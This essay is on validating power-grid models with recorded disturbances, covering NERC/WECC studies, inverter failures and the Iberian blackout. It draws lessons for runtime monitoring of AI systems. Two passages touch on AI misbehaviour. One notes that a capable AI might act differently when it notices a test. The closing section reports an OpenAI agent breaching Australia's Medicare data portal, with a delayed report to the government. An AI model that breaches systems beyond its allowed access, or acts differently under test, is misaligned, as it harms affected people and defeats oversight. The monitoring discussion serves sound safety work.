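Playback uses a real disturbance instead. A recorder at the point where the plant joins the grid captures voltage, frequency, real power and reactive power. Engineers then

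1. set the simulated plant to the output it had before the disturbance,
2. replace the rest of the grid with the recorded voltage and frequency,
3. let the model calculate the plant's real and reactive power, and
4. compare these with the recorded values.

Voltage and frequency are the inputs, and real and reactive power are what NERC (2016) calls the "measures of success" in its slides. The rest of the grid is not in the simulation, so if the recording is accurate, any difference between the simulated and recorded power comes from the plant's model. However, the recorded voltage can't react to the simulated plant. A badly tuned control might make the voltage on a real grid swing more and more widely, but in playback the voltage follows the recording whatever the control does. Playback can therefore miss an instability that arises from the interaction between a plant and the grid.

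NASPI's *Model Validation Technical Workshop* (2013), from a North American collaboration on synchronised grid measurements, describes a case in which two consultants tested the same plant and produced models that behaved differently. A recording of a real disturbance showed that both models were wrong. The owners' models that Bonneville found inaccurate had also been through a baseline test.

### A stabilizer that stopped working

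At the same workshop, Bernie Lesieutre of the University of Wisconsin presented recordings of eight disturbances at one plant over 14 months. Lesieutre estimated the model's parameters from the first two and then played back the others. The simulated output matched the recordings poorly from the fourth disturbance onwards. When Lesieutre switched off the simulated stabilizer by setting its gain to zero, all five matched well. The real stabilizer had evidently stopped working between the third and fourth disturbances.

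So the model had been right, and the plant had changed. A settings check might have missed the change. At a large hydroelectric generator in the Northwest, the status signal of a failed stabilizer still read normal. The plant's staff found the internal fault only after Bonneville's engineers noticed an odd response in the recordings and called them.

Bonneville can repeat such comparisons up to ten times a year, and in 2013 it aimed to produce a report on every plant within minutes of a disturbance. Lesieutre and NERC want engineers to use several disturbances, because a single one may not exercise every control.

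### Replaying a disturbance on the whole grid

Playback leaves out the loads and how plants affect one another. To test these, engineers simulate an entire disturbance and compare the result with recordings from many places. NERC describes this as a top-down approach, in which engineers use the differences to identify which component models to recheck.

The recordings have to be synchronised, but those from 1996 were not. *Phasor measurement units* largely solve this problem. They measure voltage and current, typically 30 to 60 times a second, and timestamp each measurement against a common reference. They also run continuously, so they capture disturbances that nobody planned or expected.

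Shetye, Jang and Overbye (2018), in *System Dynamic Model Validation using Real-Time Models and PMU Data*, explain how to set up a re-simulation. They began with the control room's estimate of the state of a large grid eight minutes before a disturbance in 2014, and attached dynamic models to 92 percent of the generation. They then ran the simulation without a disturbance. The simulated frequencies should have stayed constant, but they drifted. One cause was a 240-megawatt generator whose rating was listed in the data as only 4 megavolt-amperes. Once the researchers had corrected such errors, the frequencies stayed constant, and they could replay the recorded sequence of failures and switching.

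Running the model without a disturbance helps detect inconsistent data, but a model that stays steady in this run can still respond wrongly to a disturbance.

WECC's *Model Validation and System Performance Analysis for PDCI RAS Event* (2014) is a study of this kind. On May 30, 2013, fires in southern California caused repeated faults on the direct-current line from the Northwest. An automatic scheme disconnected generators at four dams, the grid lost a net 2,895 megawatts, and the frequency dropped from 59.97 to 59.69 hertz.

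At first, several simulated generators became unstable for no physical reason. In one case, the likely cause was that two simulation programs use opposite signs for the same voltage control, and someone had copied the number without changing its sign. The data also still contained an error that engineers had reported after a disturbance in July 2012.

After the worst errors were fixed, the simulation reproduced the initial drop in frequency and the first surge of power on the main lines reasonably well, but the simulated frequency then recovered further than the real one had. WECC suspected that too many simulated plants were responding to the low frequency, but switching off the response at several of them made little difference. The damping of the swings was right in one case and far off in others.

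| Swing | Recorded | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Slower north–south | 0.24 per second, 10.4% | 0.222 per second, 29% |
| Faster north–south | 0.39 per second, 12.15% | 0.414 per second, 12.75% |
| Colstrip | 0.698 per second, 11.66% | 0.57 per second, 37.8% |
| Unnamed | 0.891 per second, 13.65% | 0.79 per second, 8.65% |

The model predicted the faster north–south swing well, and that swing carried the most energy. WECC says the other swings were too weak to identify accurately, so measurement error may explain some of the differences. If the figures for the slower north–south swing are right, it took more than four seconds to halve in reality but less than two in the simulation.

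A good match for the whole grid can also hide gaps in the models of its parts. In WECC's *Model Validation Report for May 16, 2014 RAS Event* (2014), the simulated frequency matched the recordings quite well, although many wind plants had no dynamic model. WECC had to subtract several hundred megawatts of wind power from demand, which treated the plants as if they could not react to anything.

### How close is close enough

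NERC advises against numerical thresholds for an acceptable match. Its 2018 guideline treats playback as a yes-or-no check on whether the model performs as expected. It leaves the answer to the judgement of the engineer, who should be able to explain any difference between the simulated and measured responses. NERC is also wary of programs that adjust a model's parameters until the two responses agree, unless someone who knows the plant supervises them.

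This makes sense because an unrealistic model can score well on one recording, but it also means two competent engineers may disagree. Robert Zavadil, a consultant who fitted a wind-plant model to a recording from Oklahoma, called the match "reasonable" at the NASPI workshop, then suggested it might be more of a supporting data point than a validation and asked what validation was.

Anyone issuing a certificate can be more definite, because the safety specification shows how much error matters. If the model predicts a damping of $\hat\zeta$, may overstate it by up to $e$, and the specification requires at least $\zeta_{\min}$, the model is good enough when

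$$\hat\zeta - e \ge \zeta_{\min}.$$

On May 30, 2013, the model predicted 29 percent damping for the slower north–south swing, but the real damping was 10.4 percent. Both values are above the western engineers' danger threshold of 4 percent, so by that standard the error was not a mismatch. But on a day when the model predicted 15 percent, the same error of 18.6 percentage points would mean a real damping of −3.6 percent, and the swings would grow. A single event doesn't show whether the error would be as large on such a day.

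FERC also told NERC to consider *benchmark cases*, simulated scenarios for testing how models perform. NERC's *Consideration of FERC Order 901 Directives* (2025) rejects the idea because such cases "only test facilities within the modeling space" and do not establish whether a model accurately represents the real world. NERC relies instead on staged tests, manufacturers' tests of real hardware, and recordings of disturbances. It does require owners to compare a plant's electromagnetic transient model with the plant's simpler model, but only to check that the two are consistent.

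The same objection applies to testing an AI system in a simulator. Perfect control of a simulated tank shows that the system can handle the equation $x' = f$, but it is no evidence that the real tank follows that equation.

### A monitor derived from a proof

A proof about a system depends on assumptions, and a runtime monitor can check many of them in every cycle. Mitsch and Platzer use a theorem prover to derive the monitor from the model, along with a proof that the monitor is correct. For the tank, let $x$ be the previous level, $x^+$ the new one, $f$ the flow the controller chose and $t$ the time that has passed. The monitor requires

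$$-1 \le f \le \frac{m-x}{\varepsilon}, \qquad x^+ = x + ft, \qquad x,\,x^+ \ge 0, \qquad 0 \le t \le \varepsilon.$$

The first condition fails if the controller breaks its rule, the second if the water does not behave as the equation predicts, and the last if the controller acts too late. People easily make mistakes when they write such conditions by hand. For example, someone might write $t = 0$ because the model resets its clock to zero in each cycle, and the monitor would then reject every normal cycle.

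Monitoring the safety specification itself would be simpler, but it would detect a violation only after the tank had overflowed. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) offers some experimental support for monitoring predictions instead. Its monitors warned of a flight variable exceeding its limit, and predicting the variable worked better than watching its current value. The share of failures that the main monitor missed also stayed below the bound its designers had set.

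A real tank never follows $x^+ = x + ft$ exactly, so the monitor has to allow a small error, say 0.1 litres. If the tank holds 99 litres and the controller sets a flow of 0.2 litres per second for two seconds, the new reading should be 99.4 litres. A reading of 99.1 would set off the alarm because it is off by 0.3 litres.

Mitsch and Platzer add a *prediction monitor*, which checks before each action whether a deviation within some limit could make the next state unsafe. Suppose the real flow may exceed the chosen one by up to 0.2 litres per second. With 99 litres in a 100-litre tank, the original rule allows a flow of 0.4 litres per second. But the tank could then hold $99 + 0.6 \times 2 = 100.2$ litres after two seconds, so the backup controller takes over. This protection depends on the limit, because no monitor can guarantee that the system stays safe until the next measurement if reality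 can differ from the model by any amount.

Some alarms will come from harmless differences between the model and the world. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes a proof that a bouncing ball never rises above its starting height. To keep the proof simple, the model assumes that the ball loses no speed when it bounces. A real ball does lose speed, so it triggers the monitor, even though bouncing lower is safe. The remedy is to prove safety for a model that allows any loss of speed and derive the monitor from that model.

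### Betting against the model

If a world model gives probabilities, one surprising observation doesn't show that it is wrong, so a monitor has to collect evidence over many steps. In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) treat the monitor as a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets all of it on each observation, at odds that offer no expected profit under any probability the model allows. If the model is right, the gambler has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. Raising an alarm at 20 units therefore keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 5 percent, however long the system runs.

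Their example is an agent moving along a row of squares. According to the model, a move to the right succeeds with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85. An unmodelled wind raises this to 0.95. The gambler's money is multiplied by 1.1 when the agent moves right and by 0.4 when it slips left. Even at 0.85, the average multiplier is $0.85 \times 1.1 + 0.15 \times 0.4 = 0.995$, so the bet is fair. With the wind, the logarithm of the gambler's money grows on average by

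$$0.95 \ln 1.1 + 0.05 \ln 0.4 \approx 0.045$$

per step, and it takes about $\ln 20 / 0.045 \approx 67$ steps to reach 20 units.

Unlike this gambler, a real monitor has to learn from the observations which way to bet. Kurečka and colleagues compared several monitor designs on a row of 13 squares, where an agent tries to go left 90 percent of the time.

| What the monitor uses | Average steps until the alarm |
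|---|---|
| Full knowledge of the wind | 130 |
| The agent's position before and after each move | 350 |
| Only how likely the model considered each outcome | 1,200 |
| Separate statistics for every square and direction | 2,100 |

If each step took an hour, the delay would range from about five days to nearly three months.

The monitor that uses only the model's probabilities can also miss the wind. Suppose the agent moves left and right equally often, and the wind makes it slip on 45 percent of its moves to the left and 5 percent of its moves to the right. The average is 25 percent, as the model predicts, so this monitor detects no error even though the model is off by 20 percentage points for each direction. In tests on 925 cases in 23 environments, the design by Kurečka and colleagues detected errors sooner than earlier monitors and missed fewer of them.

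Statistical monitors have also worked on language models. In simulations for *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), a monitor for systems that look up documents before answering raised an alarm within 5,000 queries of every harmful change to one family of models. It raised none for harmless changes or unchanged systems. However, its settings did not carry over between models. When a smaller model replaced the original, calibrating on fresh data kept the miss rate at 9.9 percent, within the 10 percent target. With the old model's calibration, the miss rate was 16.4 percent.

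Robotics researchers have built monitors that look for signs that a task is failing, whether or not a model error is the cause. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) sets the alarm threshold from successful runs, which limits the share of later successful runs that trigger it, provided those runs resemble the earlier ones. *RESCUE* (2026) found that a monitor with a target of 5 percent false alarms had 26.5 percent, while one that measured disagreement among a controller's possible actions had 2.3 percent. Detection scores can also be misleading. All 262 failures in the *RESCUE* data ran for the full 220 steps, so a monitor could have scored well just by flagging long runs.

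### A quiet year proves little

Shetye and colleagues note that a dynamic model needs a disturbance before anyone can validate it, and not every disturbance is enough. Oklahoma's wind plants had produced a large number of recordings, but many showed only slight changes in voltage, so Zavadil had to search for one with a big change.

The gambler has the same difficulty. If the wind blows on only one step in a thousand, and the gambler knows when to bet, collecting 67 useful observations takes about 67,000 steps. If the stress is a single sudden fault, the first observation is the accident itself, so the gambler may never get a second one.

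An operator who reports a year without alarms should therefore also report what happened that year, including the highest demand and the largest disturbance.

### Errors that the sensors do not show

*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) covers systems in which the variables that determine whether the model is accurate cannot be measured. The monitor has to infer them from changes in other variables. Some errors don't affect those other variables, so it cannot detect them.

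For example, if the tank's sensor always reads one litre too low, the old and new readings are off by the same amount, so $x^+ = x + ft$ still holds and the monitor never raises an alarm. The monitor can also miss a slow drift. With a slack of 0.1 litres per cycle, it will accept a drift of 0.01 litres every time, but after 100 two-second cycles the error will have grown to a litre. A monitor that added up the small differences would detect the drift if its flow value were accurate enough, but it still wouldn't detect the constant error.

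Power grids also lack instruments in some important places. WECC's May 2014 study found that the Kemano power plant in British Columbia plays a very important role in how the western grid swings, but the nearest synchronised instrument was at another company's substation. WECC asked the owners to install instruments at the plant.

The operator of an AI system cannot always install a sensor. If the specification for a water company's system requires that the water not make anyone ill, the company may learn of a violation weeks later or not at all. It can monitor the chlorine level instead, but then the guarantee also depends on a model of how chlorine affects health.

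### Time to reach a safe state

An alarm helps only if the backup controller can still prevent the harm. Detecting the problem, switching controllers and bringing the system to safety must together take less time than the harm takes to occur.

If the tank holds 99 litres and an unmodelled leak from another pipe adds 0.1 litres per second, the tank will overflow in ten seconds. A statistical monitor that needs 67 two-second cycles will raise the alarm after 134 seconds. A monitor with a fixed limit of 0.1 litres of slack per cycle will detect the extra 0.2 litres after two seconds, in time to open the outlet. Fixed limits are therefore better for detecting fast errors, while statistical monitors are better for detecting small errors that persist.

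Late alarms are a problem in robotics. For one robot controller in the *RESCUE* experiments, an alarm raised at a random moment would have come too late in about 73 percent of the failures that stopping could have prevented. In one set of tests, a monitor that was good at telling failures from successes timed its alarms no better than chance.

If the controller chooses a flow that is too high, a monitor can replace the command before it reaches the valve. But if the water's behavior doesn't match the model, the monitor can only detect this afterwards. Mitsch and Platzer prove that a backup would keep the system safe in this second case if it took over the moment the deviation began. A real backup starts later, so it needs a safety margin to cover the delay.

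The backup's proof also depends on a model, and the alarm may mean that this model is wrong. If the water is rising because the inlet valve is stuck, a backup that relies on closing the valve will not help, but one that cuts power to the pump might. Ideally, the backup should work by a different mechanism from the main controller.

Backups can also interfere with one another. When a major line failed on May 16, 2014, an automatic scheme in the Northwest disconnected 2,563 megawatts of generation and briefly switched on the Chief Joseph resistor. The resulting swing set off a separate scheme at Kemano, which disconnected a generator there. WECC's simulations indicate that the grid might have stayed stable without either the resistor or the Kemano scheme, and that the resistor made the swing at Kemano larger. WECC had no dynamic model of the Kemano scheme, so planners could not have studied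 this interaction in advance.

### Probing on purpose

Besides waiting for disturbances, engineers in the West switch on the Chief Joseph resistor, which draws 1,400 megawatts, and inject test signals into the direct-current line, then record how the grid responds. These tests are brief, their size is known in advance, and the engineers can stop them if something looks wrong.

Platzer describes how a learning system could plan such experiments for itself. The system keeps several candidate models and takes only actions that are safe according to all of them. It discards a model when that model's prediction fails. It can then choose actions for which the remaining models predict different results. If the true model is among the candidates, the system will eventually find it.

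Suppose one model of the tank has an accurate sensor and another has a sensor that reads one litre too low. Filling the tank to a mark on the wall at 80 litres distinguishes them, because one model predicts a reading of 80 and the other 79. Adding ten litres does not, because both predict that the reading will rise by ten. Filling to the mark is safe under both models, since the water stays 20 litres below the brim. But if the wall has sunk and every candidate model has the old brim height, the experiment will not reveal the change.

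The water company could also test its safeguards by feeding the monitor a false reading while the tank is half empty and timing how long the backup takes to gain control. This would check the whole chain from sensor to valve, and a failure would do no harm.

But a probe small enough to be safe may be too small to reveal the error. A slight dip in voltage will not show whether a solar farm disconnects during a deep one. Some questions cannot be tested safely at all. The water company cannot find out how its customers would behave in a severe shortage without causing one, and a biologist cannot release a new virus to test a model of how it spreads. Unlike a steam turbine, people may also change their behaviour when they notice a test, and a capable AI system might do the same.

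When full-scale probing is too dangerous, the company can at first limit how much depends on the model. It could run the AI system in one small district through a summer, with staff ready to operate the pumps by hand, before connecting the rest of the town.

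## What investigations of grid failures found in the models

In 2014, FERC approved national rules for validating power plant models, but the plants have continued to surprise the engineers who rely on those models. According to NERC's 2025 alert, inverter-based resources have cut more than 15,000 megawatts of output in disturbances since 2016. Planning studies had not predicted these losses. Typically, relays isolated a short circuit within a tenth of a second, but solar or wind plants stopped supplying power even though they still had a working connection to the grid.

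### A wildfire in the Cajon Pass

NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) describes the event that revealed the problem. On August 16, 2016, the Blue Cut fire spread towards a group of high-voltage lines in southern California and caused 15 short circuits that day. At 11:45, two of the three conductors of a 500-kilovolt line shorted together. Relays cleared the fault in about 42 milliseconds, as they should, but solar plants cut their output by 1,178 megawatts.

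About 700 megawatts of this came from inverters that mismeasured the grid's frequency. They were set to disconnect within 10 milliseconds if the frequency fell to 57 hertz. The actual frequency never fell below 59.867 hertz, and it fell that far only because the solar power had been lost.

An inverter measures frequency by tracking how fast the angle of the voltage wave advances, and a short circuit can shift that angle suddenly. If the angle jumps by $\Delta\varphi$ degrees and the inverter averages over $T$ seconds, it reads

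$$f = 60 + \frac{\Delta\varphi}{360\,T}.$$

A backward phase jump of 18 degrees, averaged over one sixtieth of a second, gives a reading of 57 hertz even though no generator has slowed down. Real inverters use more complicated filtering, but the error arises the same way.

The manufacturers had chosen 57 hertz because of a NERC standard that required plants to stay connected above that frequency and allowed them to disconnect below it. But the standard's table listed "instantaneous trip" beside 57 hertz, and many manufacturers concluded that their inverters had to disconnect at once.

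Roughly another 450 megawatts was lost to *momentary cessation*, in which an inverter stays connected but stops supplying current while the voltage is abnormal, usually below 90 percent of its normal value. Those plants took about two minutes to return to their earlier output. Connection agreements for some plants in California allowed this behaviour, stating that the plants "may cease to inject current into the transmission grid during a fault". About 100 megawatts more disconnected because of excess current on the solar-panel side, which the manufacturers could not yet explain.

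Investigators found the frequency error when manufacturers fed their inverters the distorted voltage wave that substation recorders had captured. One type of inverter measured a frequency close to 57 hertz. Because the test used real hardware, it included controls that nobody had put into a model. The manufacturer of that type then agreed to make its inverters wait five seconds before disconnecting for low frequency.

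Momentary cessation was harder to remove. At least one manufacturer said 40 percent of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement to keep supplying current through a voltage dip. Some inverters came from companies that no longer existed. If the equipment can't be changed, planners need a model that includes its behaviour. NERC asked for models with cessation and disconnection thresholds taken from the installed settings.

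The simulation programs could not represent the frequency error, so when the investigators studied future risks, they left it out and assumed that the new settings would fix it. They also replaced every solar model in the study area with a simple one in which all inverters stopped below the same voltage. In a simulation of the 11:45 fault, 4,013 megawatts of solar power went into momentary cessation, about nine times the real amount. The investigators had deliberately simulated a worst case with very high solar output, so the gap does not measure the error of any plant's model.

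All 15 faults that day were of roughly the same size and duration, but only four led to a loss of solar power, so recordings of the other 11 would probably not have exposed the danger. The local utility and California's grid operator then looked for similar events and had counted 11 by May 2017, some involving less than 40 megawatts.

### Why a standard simulation misses some faults

A standard grid simulation describes the voltage at each point by one size and one angle. This assumes that the wave remains a clean 60-hertz curve and that the three conductors of a line carry equal voltages, a third of a cycle apart. If the conductors differ, the program keeps only the balanced part of the voltage, which engineers call the *positive sequence*:

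$$V_+ = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(V_A + rV_B + r^2V_C\right).$$

Here $V_A$, $V_B$ and $V_C$ are the voltages of the three conductors, and multiplying by $r$ shifts a voltage's angle by 120 degrees. In normal operation $V_+$ is 1.

Now suppose B and C touch. In the simplest case, $V_A$ stays at 1, while $V_B$ and $V_C$ both become $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. Since $r + r^2 = -1$, the formula gives $V_+ = \tfrac{1}{2}$. The simulated voltage halves, but its angle does not change. On the real line, the angles of B and C jump by 60 degrees in opposite directions. An inverter that would disconnect because of such a jump therefore stays connected in the simulation, even if the model contains the correct setting of 57 hertz.

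An electromagnetic transient model calculates the wave on each conductor, together with the inverter's control loops, in steps measured in millionths of a second. It can show the jump, the distortion and the false frequency reading. It takes a great deal of computing, so engineers usually apply it to one plant or one area and keep the standard model for the rest of the grid. NERC recommended it in 2017 for some situations, especially where the grid is weak, but the later survey showed that few planners had the staff and tools to use it.

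If this type of model leaves out the protection that disconnects the plant, it will wrongly show the plant still running, even though it simulates the wave in great detail.

### Two disturbances near Odessa

On May 9, 2021, a short circuit at a gas-fired plant near Odessa, Texas, caused solar plants to cut their output by 1,112 megawatts. NERC's *Odessa Disturbance Report* (2021) attributes 389 megawatts to inverters that lost track of the grid's voltage angle and shut down. Another 269 megawatts came from inverters that disconnected because of high voltage at their terminals, and 147 from similar protection on the cables that collect a plant's power. Momentary cessation accounted for 153 megawatts, almost five years after the Blue Cut fire drew attention to it.

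The frequency misreading seen in 2016 had become a minor cause of losses by then, so correcting known faults evidently helped. But the largest losses came from different protective functions, and the two main ones depend on details of the wave that a standard simulation does not calculate. Even if an owner had copied every setting correctly into a standard model, the model would still have predicted that most of these plants would keep running.

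The same area had a larger disturbance on June 4, 2022, involving about 1,700 megawatts of inverter-based resources. *Why Aren't We Predicting Large-Scale Disturbances?*, from ESIG, an association of grid engineers, reports that none of the models, standard or electromagnetic transient, could recreate how their plants had behaved. NERC's report, however, lists the performance of the electromagnetic transient models as unknown. By either account, planners had no model that had been shown to reproduce how these plants behaved during the disturbance.

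Four more cases followed in the West between March and June 2024. WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* reports losses of 1,046, 532 and 698 megawatts in the first three. One of them involved batteries as well as solar and wind plants. Relays again cleared every initial fault normally. These repeated failures led to NERC's alerts and its survey of plant settings.

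Because these cases are all failures, they cannot show how often the models are wrong. But the errors recur across manufacturers, regions and years, which would be unlikely if each were one owner's isolated mistake.

### When two models of one grid disagree

Some errors can be found without waiting for a disturbance. On September 8, 2011, the loss of a single line from Arizona led to a blackout within 11 minutes for about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Mexico. A joint inquiry by FERC and NERC found that the model that operators used to test possible failures in real time was inconsistent with the planning model for the western grid, and that the two gave conflicting results.

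The inquiry put most of the blame on inadequate planning for the day and on operators who could not see enough of their neighbours' grids. The disagreement between the models was still a warning, and an engineer could have found it at any time by giving both the same starting conditions, simulating the loss of the same line and comparing the flows. A difference would have proved that at least one model was wrong.

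The Blue Cut investigators compared two models in much this way. WECC and Southern California Edison, the local utility, each simulated a fault after which every solar plant with a voltage below 90 percent disconnected permanently. In WECC's simulation the frequency fell to 59.37 hertz, low enough for automatic devices to start cutting off customers. In Southern California Edison's it fell only to 59.623 hertz, and customers kept their power. NERC lists several possible reasons for the difference, including different generators in operation and different models of the loads. WECC's simulation also lost more solar power, about 7,200 megawatts against 5,563. The two models described different operating conditions, so neither was necessarily wrong, but a certificate based on only one of them would not have shown how much the result depended on those conditions.

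### Too much voltage in Spain

Investigators traced the blackout of April 28, 2025 in Spain and Portugal mainly to equipment, operation and rules rather than to models. It was Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), a summary from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators. A panel of 49 experts published a 472-page final report on March 20, 2026, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* recounts it in detail.

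In the half hour before the collapse, the grid had two episodes of swings. The first, at 0.63 swings per second, came from unstable power electronics in southern Spain. The second, at 0.2 per second, was a familiar pattern in which large parts of Europe swing against one another. Operators stopped the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this also raised the voltage. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, and voltage rises when a grid has more of it than its equipment can absorb.

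From 12:32, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Most Spanish renewable plants ran at a *fixed power factor*, which keeps reactive power in constant proportion to real power:

$$Q = P\tan\theta,$$

where $P$ is the real power, $Q$ the reactive power absorbed and $\theta$ a fixed angle. With a power factor of 0.98, for example, $\tan\theta$ is about 0.2, so a cut of 500 megawatts removes about 100 megavars of absorption, whatever the voltage is doing. Plants that responded to the voltage would have absorbed more as it rose.

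The higher voltage then made generators disconnect. Each disconnection removed more absorption, which raised the voltage further. Most of the times below come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the panel's briefing to the press. The last two come from Power Magazine and the trade publication Digital Substation.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected, with 355 MW of generation |
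| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz lost 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces began to lose another 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnected |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current line to France disconnected |
| 12:33:29 | The blackout was complete |

Automatic devices cut off customers as planned, but they were designed for a shortage of generation, which lowers the frequency, and could not stop a cascade driven by high voltage. Operators also had shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, but had to switch them on by hand. They had switched some of them off minutes earlier, when the swings briefly lowered the voltage, and only about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was in use at 12:32.

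The panel lists several more failures of this sort among the causes. Some large conventional generators absorbed less reactive power than they should have. Others disconnected at voltages they were required to withstand, and Digital Substation counts at least ten disconnections that broke the rules. EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, adds that fewer generators able to control voltage were scheduled for that day than for any earlier day in 2025. A plant had become unavailable the night before, and nobody had replaced it.

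None of these findings identifies an error in a grid model. According to Digital Substation, the operators' calculations that morning showed that the grid could survive the loss of any single line or generator. This result is largely consistent with the failure, because the grid lost many generators within seconds. A planner who assumed that every plant would comply would have been too optimistic, but the panel blames the plants' settings and weak enforcement of the rules.

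One cause resembles a flaw in a safety specification. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, but generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. The grid could therefore be within its permitted range while its generators were about to disconnect. A verifier that checked only whether the voltage stayed below 435 kilovolts would have accepted that state, however accurate its world model was.

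### What the Iberian panel could and could not reconstruct

The panel's simulations indicated that larger reserves for absorbing reactive power could have stopped the cascade. More inertia from rotating mass would not have kept Spain synchronized with Europe, because the loss of generators too quickly weakened the forces that hold the two grids together. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from Britain's energy research centre, also rejects the popular explanation that the collapse happened because Spain had too little inertia.

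Such answers can be trusted only as far as the simulated grid followed the real one, and the recordings limit how well the two can be compared. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the final report as saying that many records lacked timestamps accurate enough to establish the exact order of events. The transmission operators could not see part of the grid, so the panel had to estimate how much power some disconnections removed. The panel warns that its table of events may omit some losses.

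The causes of some disconnections are also unknown. The owners of several plants told the panel that they had no recordings of the fault. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that two groups of plants at Badajoz disconnected 0.36 seconds apart, and that in October 2025 the panel did not know why. An instrument showed 435.4 kilovolts at the time of the first disconnection, but such instruments calculate each value over a short interval, so the reading may already have included the effect of losing the plants. The threshold was 435 kilovolts, so the voltage before the disconnection may have been too low to justify it.

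These gaps weaken the simulated result about reactive power more than the one about inertia. The inertia result depends mostly on how much generation was lost and when. The reactive power result also depends on why it was lost, because better voltage control would not have prevented disconnections that had another cause. The general explanation is still strong, since several disconnections have a known link to high voltage and the voltage rose after each loss. WattClarity nevertheless questions how complete the panel's diagram of causes can be.

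Digital Substation reports that the panel also could not fully reconstruct the earlier swings because too few places had synchronised instruments.

Several of the panel's recommendations are meant to make the next investigation easier. Power Magazine reports that operators should

- share dynamic models across continental Europe and use them to improve damping,
- save a common snapshot of the grid model immediately after a major event, so that everyone simulates the same conditions,
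- install more synchronised instruments and use them to detect swings as they happen,
- check that generators' protection settings match what the grid needs, and
- study small solar installations, which neither the transmission nor the local operators could observe.

The panel also recommends that generators control voltage actively and that operators switch shunt reactors automatically. Its recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to check whether anyone follows them.

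### Four ways for a model to be wrong

Investigators have found four main types of error in grid models. A *missing component* is a part of the real grid that the model leaves out. A *wrong parameter* is a number that was never correct, and an *outdated setting* is one that was correct until the equipment changed. An *unsuitable type of model* cannot represent the relevant behaviour, whatever numbers an engineer enters. The table sorts the errors from these investigations and the earlier cases by type.

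| Error | Type | Check that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic control in the western model, 1996 | Missing component | Replaying an earlier disturbance on the whole grid |
| Solar models without momentary cessation, 2016 | Missing component | Settings check that asks about it, or playback of a deep voltage dip |
| 240 MW generator with a rating of 4 megavolt-amperes, 2014 | Wrong parameter | Settings check, or a simulation without a disturbance |
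| Conflict between real-time and planning models, 2011 | Probably a wrong parameter in at least one | Running both on the same case |
| Stabilizer that had stopped working | Outdated setting | Repeated playback |
| Inverters that misread frequency, 2016 | Unsuitable type of model | Feeding recorded waves into a real inverter |
| Inverters that lost track of the voltage angle, 2021 | Unsuitable type of model | Comparing an electromagnetic transient model with recorded waves |

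When the threshold in a planner's file differs from the one in the inverter, it is not always clear whether the file was wrong from the start or a technician later changed the inverter's setting. NERC's survey compared the two thresholds but did not establish why they differed. This matters because more frequent checks help only if the setting changed.

A settings check can catch many wrong parameters and outdated settings, and a safety proof can cover them by allowing a wide enough range of values. Neither remedy works when the type of model is unsuitable. In 2016, a planner could have confirmed that the model and the inverter both had a threshold of 57 hertz, but this would not have helped because the simulated inverter never received the false reading.

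It therefore makes sense to ask what kind of model the hazard requires before checking any numbers. A model of the water tank that records only hourly average levels cannot show a ten-second overflow, no matter how accurate the averages are.

The Iberian blackout is not in the table because the panel did not trace it to a modeling error. But the panel's findings suggest two errors that other planners could make. They could model plants with the protection settings that the rules require instead of the ones installed, which would be a wrong parameter. They could also leave out the disconnection of rooftop solar panels, which would be a missing component. These panels were too small for operators to monitor individually, but data from inverter manufacturers showed that many disconnected as the voltage rose.

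### What an investigator needs

The Blue Cut investigation succeeded because recorders at the substations were fast enough to capture the waveform, which showed the problem. The utility's ordinary monitoring system took a reading about once every four seconds, an interval almost a hundred times as long as the fault. Its readings could show that solar output had fallen but not why, and NERC warns that they may have missed part of the loss. In Spain, some plant owners lacked records that no later analysis could replace.

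Recordings also need accurate clocks, or investigators cannot tell which of the Badajoz plants disconnected first. Investigators also need the model and settings that were in use at the time of the failure. If the operator has overwritten them with a newer version, investigators may simulate a grid that no longer has the fault.

A duty to report small events gives investigators more evidence. The Iberian panel wants operators to examine every unexpected disconnection during normal operation, so they can correct faulty settings before several plants fail together. The eleven California events support this recommendation. A loss of 30 megawatts harms no one, but it can reveal a faulty setting that hundreds of other inverters share.

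Investigators also need data that belongs to plant owners and manufacturers. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* reports that the transmission operators in Portugal and France delivered their data on time, but collecting data from other companies in Spain was harder. European law gave the expert panel a mandate to investigate, but the panel still had to write to Spain's ministry and transmission operator about the data. The panel recommends a permanent framework for sharing data so that the next investigation does not begin with legal negotiations.

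The panel states that its report leaves liability to national authorities. This should make owners more willing to explain what happened, though an owner who expects a lawsuit still has a reason to say little. The Blue Cut task force included employees of inverter manufacturers, who understood the control software but were helping to judge their own companies' products. The Iberian panel put experts from two unaffected operators in charge and kept the Spanish and Portuguese operators as members, which seems a better balance.

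### Three months before a government heard of an AI incident

A blackout is immediately obvious to everyone, but when an AI system does something it should not, the people affected may have no way of noticing, so they depend on its developer to tell them. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the government did not learn of it until September. The incident shows how long a developer's report can take to reach the people responsible for the affected system, but it is not evidence about how well world models work, because nobody had verified this agent against one.

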